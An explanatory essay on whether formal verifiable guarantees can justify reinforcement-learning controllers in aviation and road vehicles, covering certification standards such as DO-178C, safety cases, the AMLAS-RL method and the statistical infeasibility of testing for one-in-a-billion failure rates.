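# Can verifiable guarantees justify reinforcement learning in safety-critical control?

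## Learned controllers and what certification demands

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the controller until the scores are high. The controller is usually a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that no engineer wrote and nobody can read as a list of rules. Engineers would like to use such controllers in aircraft, road vehicles and industrial plant, but regulators in those fields expect a maker to justify a design in detail, which is hard to do for a list of weights. One proposed solution is a verifiable guarantee, a checkable result that the whole system meets a stated safety condition under a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings.

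### The control loop

A controller reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to a motor, a valve or a brake. The command changes the physical system, which engineers call the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a car or a reactor. The sensors register the change and the controller computes again, so plant and controller together form a closed loop. Errors can build up because each command alters the state to which the next one responds. When a program mislabels a photograph, the error doesn't affect the next one, but a controller that brakes slightly late then faces a worse state, possibly one that nobody tested.

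Automatic control is much older than machine learning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces it from mechanical governors through analogue autopilots to digital computers. In all of these, a person worked out the rule that turns measurements into commands.

A cart rolls along a straight track towards a fixed barrier. Its distance from the barrier is *d* metres and its speed is *v* metres per second. Ten times a second, the controller reads both numbers and commands the cart either to accelerate at a constant rate *a* or to brake at a constant rate *b*. One step of acceleration raises the speed to *v* + 0.1*a* and shortens the distance by 0.1*v* + 0.005*a*. One step of braking lowers the speed to *v* − 0.1*b* and shortens the distance by 0.1*v* − 0.005*b*, unless the cart stops partway through the step, in which case it stays at rest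 until the next command. The cart should get close to the barrier quickly but must never touch it. The controller is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, the situation at one moment is called the state, here the pair (*d*, *v*), and the command is called the action. The policy is the rule that maps what the controller senses to an action, and training is the search for a good policy. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe the cycle in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The policy outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to high reward. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes,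 weighted by their probability.

Engineers choose the reward. For the cart they might give one point for every metre covered and subtract 1,000 points for a collision.

The algorithm must try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects (exploration) as well as repeat the best ones found so far (exploitation). A cart in training will hit the barrier many times, which is the main reason for training in simulation. The teaching case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* shows the usual sequence. In a simulator, the agent receives a list of numbers describing the aircraft in a sector, including bearings, distances and vertical separations. A neural network turns the list into a probability for each possible action, and the reward combines several aims, including safe separation. After training, the developers freeze the policy and run it on live traffic data,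 but the agent does not communicate directly with the pilots.

A heavy penalty for collisions does not prohibit them. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, penalties during training do not ensure that the finished policy will avoid unsafe actions, even when it only exploits what it has learned. One reason is that the penalty is averaged over many runs. If the cart collides in one run out of 10,000, the penalty lowers its average score by 0.1 points per run. A policy that stops 20 centimetres nearer the barrier gains 0.2 points per run, so it scores higher on average despite the collisions.

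Conventional control design starts from equations that describe the system. For a cart on a track, these fit on one line and a student could derive a good braking rule from them, so reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Conventional design does poorly when the equations are missing or too complicated to work with. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) see reinforcement learning as appealing in complex, changing environments where an explicit model of how the system and its surroundings interact is unavailable or hard to build. A controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator that steps thousands of interacting parts forward in time, even if no engineer could derive a control law from that simulator. This appeal is in tension with the idea of a guarantee, because a proof also needs an explicit model.

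### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

After training, engineers can either fix the weights or let them keep changing in service. The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats these as separate problems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a system "learned AI" if it stays static in operation and "learning AI" if it keeps changing.

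A frozen policy is one whose weights are fixed. It still responds to its surroundings, but the function from sensor readings to commands does not change after approval, so evidence about it still applies. The manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the policy and issue an update. The FAA then expects the new version to go through assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can issue updates.

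A policy that keeps learning changes after the regulator has approved it. If an assessor accepts the cart's network on Monday and its weights change by Tuesday, the cart is then running a function that no one has examined. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify such a system version by version, so assurance would have to address the learning process itself, which it leaves to research. It also warns that a system may adapt in ways that make it worse, and raises recurrent certification as one possible response. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) frames the problem in terms of the safety case, the structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case rests on predictions about how the system will behave. With continual learning, those predictions could stop holding at any time, and the argument would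 then need review.

Bragg and Habli note that a system that learns in service might find ways of reducing risk that its designers never thought of, and that very tight constraints could leave it less safe overall. This may well be true on average over a long period, but it gives an assessor little evidence about the weights in use on a given day, and any proof about a set of weights no longer applies once they change.

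### Hazards, severity and tolerable failure rates

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. An accident is the harm that follows when a hazard is not controlled well enough. In Bragg and Habli's example of a canister of high-pressure gas, the pressure is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. Stronger metal lowers the risk, and a relief valve lowers it further.

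The FAA's advisory circular on large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure, when the aircraft needs it, would be catastrophic. This is narrower than the common usage, which often covers anything that can hurt someone. The circular sorts failure conditions, meaning the effects of failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it, into five classes of severity, and more severe conditions have to be rarer.

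| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest tolerable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
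| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The last figure comes from a fairly simple calculation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the objective became fewer than one. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the total flying time of one aircraft type. All aeroplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and no catastrophic failure should occur in that time.

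Cars may need something similar. The US has a little over ten road deaths per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept even one per billion miles from self-driving cars. They think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible, which would match or exceed the safety of airliners.

A low calculated failure rate is not enough for approval. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. Failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Two copies of the same learned controller compute the same wrong command from the same readings, so adding a second copy does not protect against a mistake in the policy.

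### How conventional software earns approval

Testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry standards divide this work. ARP4754 covers the development of the whole system, ARP4761 its safety assessment, DO-254 electronic hardware and DO-178 software.

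DO-178C, the edition in use, scales the required effort with the severity of a potential software failure. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to level A, and the levels run down to E for software with no effect on safety. Each level has its own list of objectives.

At its core, the process links hazards to code. Hazard analysis yields high-level requirements, which state what the software must achieve. Designers refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Traceability means that the developer records these links so that an assessor can go from any line of code to the requirement it serves, or from a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. In a conventionally programmed cart, the high-level requirement might be that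 the cart shall not touch the barrier. A low-level requirement could then be to command the brake if *d* is below the limit that a table gives for the current *v*. A single "if" statement implements this in the code.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the detailed design meets the requirements, and correctness means that the code implements the design. For innocuity, the developer has to show that any code not derived from a requirement, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. Much of this checking is done by reading, and at levels A and B, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a dedicated reviewer typically does it so that authors do not check their own work.

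Tests come from the requirements, and structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that the analysis is meant either to show that the tests were adequate or to supply the data for improving them. Level C calls for tests that execute every statement. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the cart's code brakes when "*d* is below the limit and *v* is above zero", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A line that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not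 be there.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors examine the software's design and how it was developed, become confident that it contains few or no faults, and infer that it will seldom fail. A feasible amount of testing adds support, but nobody in this process measures a failure rate of one in a billion. The inference depends on a design that people can examine and understand.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

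Replacing the "if" statement with a trained network leaves the top and bottom of the chain intact. At the top, "the cart shall not touch the barrier" is as good a requirement as before. At the bottom, the network's code is ordinary multiplication and addition, and engineers can use established methods to check that the onboard computer runs exactly the network that training produced.

The FAA locates the break in traceability at the step where a designer would normally derive low-level requirements and justify each by reference to the level above. In a trained network, the weights take the place of the low-level requirements, and nobody can trace them upwards. Suppose that one weight in the cart's network is 0.0371. It affects the calculation for many combinations of *d* and *v*, and no requirement explains why it is not 0.0372. The innocuity check is also less effective, because an assessor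 cannot separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that don't.

Structural coverage becomes easy to achieve and close to worthless. Processing a single reading of *d* and *v* executes nearly every line of the network's code, so the first test already gives almost full statement coverage. But that test doesn't show how the cart behaves at other speeds and distances, because differences in behaviour come from the numbers in the computation and hardly at all from the program's branches.

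In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues checked a network that recognises airport signs from a camera on the aircraft against the standard, objective by objective. They aimed at level C and examined 23 objectives that level D does not already impose. They met 14 directly and covered four more, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing the network model. For the remaining five, including the tracing of low-level to high-level requirements and the coverage of program statements, they had to argue from the architecture of the system. They added a second network with a different structure, training data and programming language, plus a monitor that suppresses the output when the two networks disagree. Most of the established process therefore still applies to a trained network, at least at this middle level of criticality, but the objectives that fail are the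 ones that connect the design to its purpose.

A learned controller is probably harder to fit into existing certification standards than a sign reader. Dmitriev and colleagues could treat the training images as high-level requirements, and they labelled each image with the written requirements it served, such as fog, dusk or a distance of 10 to 12 metres. Werner and colleagues trace the shortcomings of the existing standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples. The reward and the simulator shape the policy, and the states visited in training depend on what the partly trained policy does. A reward function may be short and readable, but DO-178C has no objective that links it to the resulting weights. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), added reinforcement learning to its draft guidance only in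 June.

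## The argument and its premises

The argument for verifiable guarantees relies on proofs about a controller's behaviour instead of an account of its design. If someone can prove what a controller will and won't do, it matters less that nobody can trace its weights to a requirement. In full, the argument runs:

1. An operator may put a controller in charge of a hazard only if there is justified confidence that it will cause harm no more often than a stated bound.
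2. That confidence depends on what people have shown about the controller's behaviour, and not on how they made it or whether anyone understands its inside.
3. Engineers can obtain guarantees about the behaviour of useful learned policies, either by proving the policy safe or by proving a guard around it.
4. The model, the specification and the code behind the guarantee match the real system closely enough.

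Therefore, a regulator may license a learned policy that has such a guarantee.

A specification states precisely what must never happen or what must eventually happen. The model is the mathematical description of the plant and its surroundings used in the proof. A guard checks each command at run time and replaces the unsafe ones. For the cart, the specification is that *d* stays above zero, and the model describes how a step of acceleration or braking changes *d* and *v*. Engineers could prove that the trained network never drives the cart into the barrier, or they could leave the network unproved and add a guard that allows acceleration only when the cart would still have room to stop afterwards.

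Premise 1 is ordinary safety engineering, and the FAA's bounds on failure rates for large aeroplanes are one example. The objection is that somebody has to choose the bound, and people disagree about how to trade safety against values such as privacy and liberty, as Bragg and Habli point out about learned systems generally.

Premise 2 departs from conventional certification, in which assessors gain confidence by examining a design. The argument for the premise is that a cart that always stops in time is equally safe whether an engineer wrote the braking rule or a training program found it. The objection is that an assessor who can't follow how a controller works has no basis for trusting it in situations the proof doesn't cover.

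Premise 3 is a claim about what engineers can currently do. In a simple case from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), engineers can certify a controller if it and its surroundings cannot together reach an unsafe state. The objection, which *SMC-ES* (2026) uses to motivate a new method, is that existing learning algorithms that scale to complex systems generally cannot provide guarantees about the closed loop. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the lack of rigorous guarantees still limits the use of reinforcement learning where the stakes are high.

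Premise 4 connects the proof to the physical world. Fulton and Platzer (2018) favour the approach, but they raise an objection to this premise in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, where they call discrepancies between model and reality inevitable for physical systems in open environments.

### Who has made the argument

Fulton and Platzer make a narrow, conditional version of the argument. They say that industry practice for cars and aeroplanes requires evidence of safety, and that testing alone cannot supply it for something like a self-driving car. They therefore restrict a learning program to actions that an existing proof covers, and prove that the safety result carries over to whatever the program learns. Their theorem assumes that the environment is modelled accurately, which makes premise 4 an explicit condition.

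Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a much broader proposal. They worry mainly about AI systems that may become more capable than people, but their examples include self-driving cars. They want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. A "guaranteed safe" system, in their sense, comes with a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing effort grows.

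Their definition already contains most of the numbered argument. It requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, which corresponds to premise 1. They secure premise 4 by requiring the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. They state premise 2 almost outright when they say that the approach is neutral about how the AI was produced and that the guarantee holds even if the system remains uninterpretable.

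Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand the world model, which describes the controller's surroundings, because people have to trust it. They don't require the controller itself to be understandable. They think the world model may be much easier to make understandable because, for example, the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

They rank each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 0 means having no model, level 1 is a machine-learned black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by experts, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. Specifications run from 0 to 7, with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 and everything that humans might want at level 7. Verifiers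 run from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 8 the evaluator knows how much of the state space is still uncovered. At level 9 the bound on the probability of failure is sound, meaning the true probability is never higher, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check. A proof that the cart never touches the barrier would reach at least level 9 as verification, but its specification would only be at level 3.

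They respond to the worry that no world model is accurate enough by arguing that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The cart's controller takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the proof supports a probability of about 96.5% that the cart gets through an hour without a collision. To support a failure rate of one in a billion hours, ε would have to be about three in 100 trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure for a real track.

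The self-driving car in their examples has a fallback for when the model fails. Its specification is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. Onboard monitors check whether the assumptions about roads, weather and other traffic still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup maintains a smaller core of safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions. Just switching off the main controller would be dangerous, because a moving car always needs a controller.

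### The strong and the weak conclusion

"A regulator may license the policy" can mean that a guarantee is enough for a licence (the strong reading) or that it is one piece of evidence an assessor weighs along with others (the weak reading).

The four premises do not establish the strong reading even if they are all true. Under Premise 1, an operator may use a controller *only if* there is justified confidence in its safety. There could be other requirements, such as protection against tampering or a maintenance plan, and a defender of the strong reading would have to add a premise that there are none. The specification would also have to cover every kind of harm that counts towards the bound. For example, a proof that the cart never touches the barrier does not show that hard braking won't injure a passenger.

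The main proponents do not quite defend the strong reading. Fulton and Platzer recommend building verified models into safety cases, which is the weak reading. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees and that experiments alone cannot provide them. This makes a guarantee necessary for a licence, but not necessarily sufficient. They also recommend using a range of methods, including less demanding ones such as testing, and several layers of protection in case one fails.

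The most ambitious version came from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and announced that the programme was widening its tools from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current director, Ammann, judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

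The programme still includes control systems, and Ammann describes one design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate for all three together. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit. That fits the weak reading better than the strong one, since people would have to do this auditing even if proofs were flawless and took no effort to produce.

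### How a guarantee enters a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. The top box contains a claim, for example that the cart is acceptably safe. A strategy splits this claim into narrower goals, and the splitting continues until evidence can support each goal directly. Other boxes record the context and assumptions under which the argument holds.

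A proof is one kind of step in such a diagram. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, list five kinds of step that occur in real safety cases. An engineer can divide a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make a vague term precise, support the claim directly with evidence, or settle it by calculation or proof. Each step needs a side claim to justify it.

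Suppose the claim is that the cart never hits the barrier. The engineer first makes this precise by stating that *d* stays above zero whenever the cart starts at least 50 metres away at no more than 5 metres per second. A proof establishes this for the model. The side claims are that the real brakes achieve the rate *b*, the sensors measure *d* and *v* correctly, and the onboard computer runs the same network that the proof covers. Conventional software checks can support the claim about the computer, but the claims about the brakes and sensors need measurements.

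Bloomfield and colleagues also want engineers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log of a run in which the cart hit the barrier. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if rain halves the braking rate, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it is no longer a reason to believe the cart will stop in time.

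Guidance from the University of York lists formal verification alongside testing and describes its result as "irrefutable evidence", though only about formally specified properties. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, warn that traditional formal methods assume engineers can determine what a system does from its design and implementation, which they say does not hold for machine-learning systems as a whole. A proof also does not close every gap elsewhere in the assurance case. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps compared with conventional safety-critical systems and think a combination of new methods may help reduce them.

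### The York argument for reinforcement learning

Bragg and Habli sketch a safety case for reinforcement learning in the same notation. Their top goal, G1, is that the system is acceptably safe. They assume the system keeps learning in service, so they divide G1 by what it is doing. It may be running in a safe configuration (G2), changing safely to a new one (G3), moving safely towards a fail-safe state with limited functions (G4), or already in that state (G5). They leave the evidence for these goals to later work.

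For the cart, G4 and G5 are easy to prove. A stationary cart cannot hit a fixed barrier, and braking stops the cart in time whenever its stopping distance, *v*²/2*b*, is less than *d*. G2 requires a proof about the current weights or about a guard. G3 is much harder, because a proof about the policy would have to cover every network that learning might produce. A guard could avoid this difficulty if it kept the cart safe whatever the weights were. With a frozen policy, G3 doesn't arise until the manufacturer issues an update.

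Bragg and Habli regard the choice of reward and cost as critical. If it is too protective, reinforcement learning may offer little benefit, and if it is too liberal, the risk could rise significantly. They also count harms other than accidents as costs. For example, a new configuration might increase the safety margin but compromise someone's privacy. The system would then need a way to decide whether the people affected would accept the trade-off, and when to consult them.

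A proof about a finished policy does not depend on the reward used to train it. It can show that the policy respects a limit, but not that the limit is the right one. The diagram includes what counts as acceptable and who the stakeholders are as context for G1, and people have to settle both.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie and colleagues turn this kind of outline into a procedure by adapting AMLAS, a six-stage method that Paterson and colleagues designed mainly for components that learn from labelled examples. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) suggests AMLAS as guidance for certified air systems. Each stage of the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, produces part of the safety argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. The running example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe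 zones.

In Stage 1, the team sets the scope by studying the vehicle, its surroundings and its hazards, partly through a HAZOP, a structured review of how a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. It derives three requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions. No proof can show that these are the right requirements. In the original AMLAS, the safety argument rests on the explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the requirements correctly.

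In stage 2, the team translates the requirements into a form that suits the learned component, which can take a lot of work. Paterson and colleagues start with the requirement that a car's camera system correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, along with limits on false detections and position errors. They translate these into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The delivery vehicle's policy has complete control of the vehicle, so its requirements carry over unchanged. Teams usually validate a translation through expert review and simulation, though a proof could in principle show that one formal requirement implies another.

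Stage 3 concerns data, which here comes from the simulator that generates the states from which the policy learns. The simulator has to replicate real dynamics and cover the operating environment adequately. Proof cannot establish either, because both are comparisons between a program and the physical world. Imrie and colleagues stipulate that their simulator is perfect. At this stage the developers also plan the training and their own tests, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.

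The developers train the policy in stage 4. They reward progress towards the goal and penalise collisions and time in unsafe zones. The penalty for a collision is 100 times the penalty for a time step in an unsafe zone. In 1,000 trials with random positions, the policy reached the goal on 60.2% of missions and collided on 7.56%, so they passed it on. This stage involves no proof and, if premise 2 is right, needs none, because how the policy was produced does not matter.

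A guarantee belongs in stage 5, verification. The independent team ran 500 trials with random positions and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, in which a program checks whether a mathematical description of a system has a given property. The description was a Markov chain, a set of situations with the probability of moving from each one to the next. The team estimated these probabilities from 5,000 more trials.

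| Measure | Requirement | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 on a mission | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues take the random trials and the model checking as both showing that the vehicle complies. However, near the obstacle it did not meet the requirements on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones, so they advise going back to stage 3.

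The model checking provides a fairly weak guarantee. The program's calculation is only as accurate as the chain, which the team estimated and simplified. The chain records the vehicle's remaining energy, its distances from the obstacle and the zones, and whether it has arrived or crashed. It does not record direction, so it does not distinguish a vehicle heading for the obstacle from one driving away from it. A result of 60.4% from 5,000 trials is also too close to the 60% requirement to rule out a true rate slightly below it. The limit of 20 time steps is supposed to apply to every mission, but the team checked only the average, which was 17.52. Many missions could still have taken far more than 20 steps.

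The printed specification also contains a mistake. The definitions assign 2 to a collision and 3 to reaching the goal, but the formulas for the model checker swap the two numbers. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and reach the goal on at most 10%. The published results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a printing error. But a model checker would accept a vehicle that satisfied the literal formulas, and only a person who knew their purpose would notice the problem.

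A proof that covered every state of the simulated vehicle would be much better. It would remove the sampling error and could treat the 20 steps as a real limit. It would still depend on the requirements from stage 1 and the simulator from stage 3.

In stage 6, the team integrates the policy into the complete system and tests it in operational scenarios. The example vehicle doesn't reach this stage, but Imrie and colleagues say the team would record sequences of behaviour, especially around crashes and entries into unsafe zones, and might add a shield that replaces dangerous commands with safe ones. Engineers may be able to prove that the shield works as specified, but they can't prove that the specification covers everything that matters. Imrie and colleagues imagine a policy that has learned always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its goods.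 A correct proof could still show that this policy meets all three requirements.

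## Why testing alone cannot license a controller

Imrie and colleagues needed only a few hundred simulated trials to compare their delivery vehicle's collision rate with a limit of 10%. But nobody can run enough trials to check that an aircraft function meets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is the main reason the argument for learned controllers relies on proof.

### What failure-free hours can show

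If the cart hits the barrier at a constant average rate of λ collisions per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the probability that it gets through *n* hours without a collision is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. After *n* collision-free hours, engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that gave such a run a probability below 5%. Setting e<sup>−λ*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3, so *n* collision-free hours support a collision rate of no more than about 3/*n* per hour.

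For the four numerical limits that the FAA applies to large aeroplanes, the rule gives these test times:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | A thousand units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

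If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so the last row would need 4.7 billion hours. The rule also assumes that every unit runs the same frozen policy, that conditions occur as often in the test as they will in service, and that somebody notices every failure.

### The two papers of 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy of the system would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were rarely cheap enough to test more than ten copies.

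One of the shortcuts they then examined was to fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs, and extrapolate from it. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

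Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence predicts. Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but when failures are this rare, that takes as long as testing the whole system. Networks trained separately in the same simulator probably have a similar problem, since they can all learn from the same simulator error.

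Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring it by experiment, and they liked neither option. A NASA page that Butler maintained argues that because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion, life-critical systems need the most rigorous development available, which means formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify and prove what a system does. Their 1993 paper is more guarded, noting that no experiment could show that formal verification produces software this reliable either, so anyone who prefers it has to do so on other grounds.

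Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial belief as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *n* hours without a failure should give even odds that the next *n* hours will also be failure-free, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Starting with a favourable opinion helps, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

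A good track record does not justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one-in-12 chance of failure.

Littlewood and Strigini did not regard proof as a complete solution. A proof can contain a mistake, and even a correct one applies only to a description of the product and its surroundings. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they did not think any existing problem qualified.

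### Counting miles

Road vehicles have an easier target per hour and far larger fleets. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/*n* rule with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

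A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so testing it requires more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

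A larger fleet would need less time. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days and 11 billion in a little over five years. But a fleet of that size is more or less a public service, so the regulator would have to let the cars onto the road before most of this evidence existed.

The calculation also assumes that the car, its surroundings and the pattern of driving stay the same throughout. Strigini noted this in a mailing-list discussion, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, though he defended the calculation's conclusion. A developer who updates the software during those five years is no longer testing the same system.

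### Prior evidence, faster tests and lower targets

Conventional certification can support stronger claims than testing alone because assessors also examine the design. Bloomfield and Rushby quantify this with conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident that the design contains no faults. For the remaining 5%, they assume the worst-case failure rate, one low enough to stay hidden during the test but high enough to cause failures later. Under these assumptions, Bloomfield and Rushby say, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely.

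Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with what they call bootstrapping. A new system has few units in service, so its first year may total only 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. If that year passes without failures, it supports a second year with more units and more hours, and so on. Early users run a greater risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the risk is acceptable throughout.

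In this method the tests add less confidence than they appear to. If the assessors are 95% confident that the system has no faults, then before testing starts they are already at least 95% confident that it will run for any number of hours without failure. After *n* failure-free hours, the worst-case probability of another 10*n* is about 96.4%. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour below one in a billion, they would need about 19 million failure-free hours. Most of the confidence comes from examining the design, and that confidence can be misplaced. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that claims of sufficiently improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong, even after intensive and expensive analysis.

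It is hard to say where the initial 95% would come from for a learned policy. Bloomfield and Rushby base it on a thorough understanding of the design, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. The obvious substitute is a proof about the policy or about a guard around it. Tests would then only have to check the proof's assumptions, which is much more manageable than counting very rare collisions.

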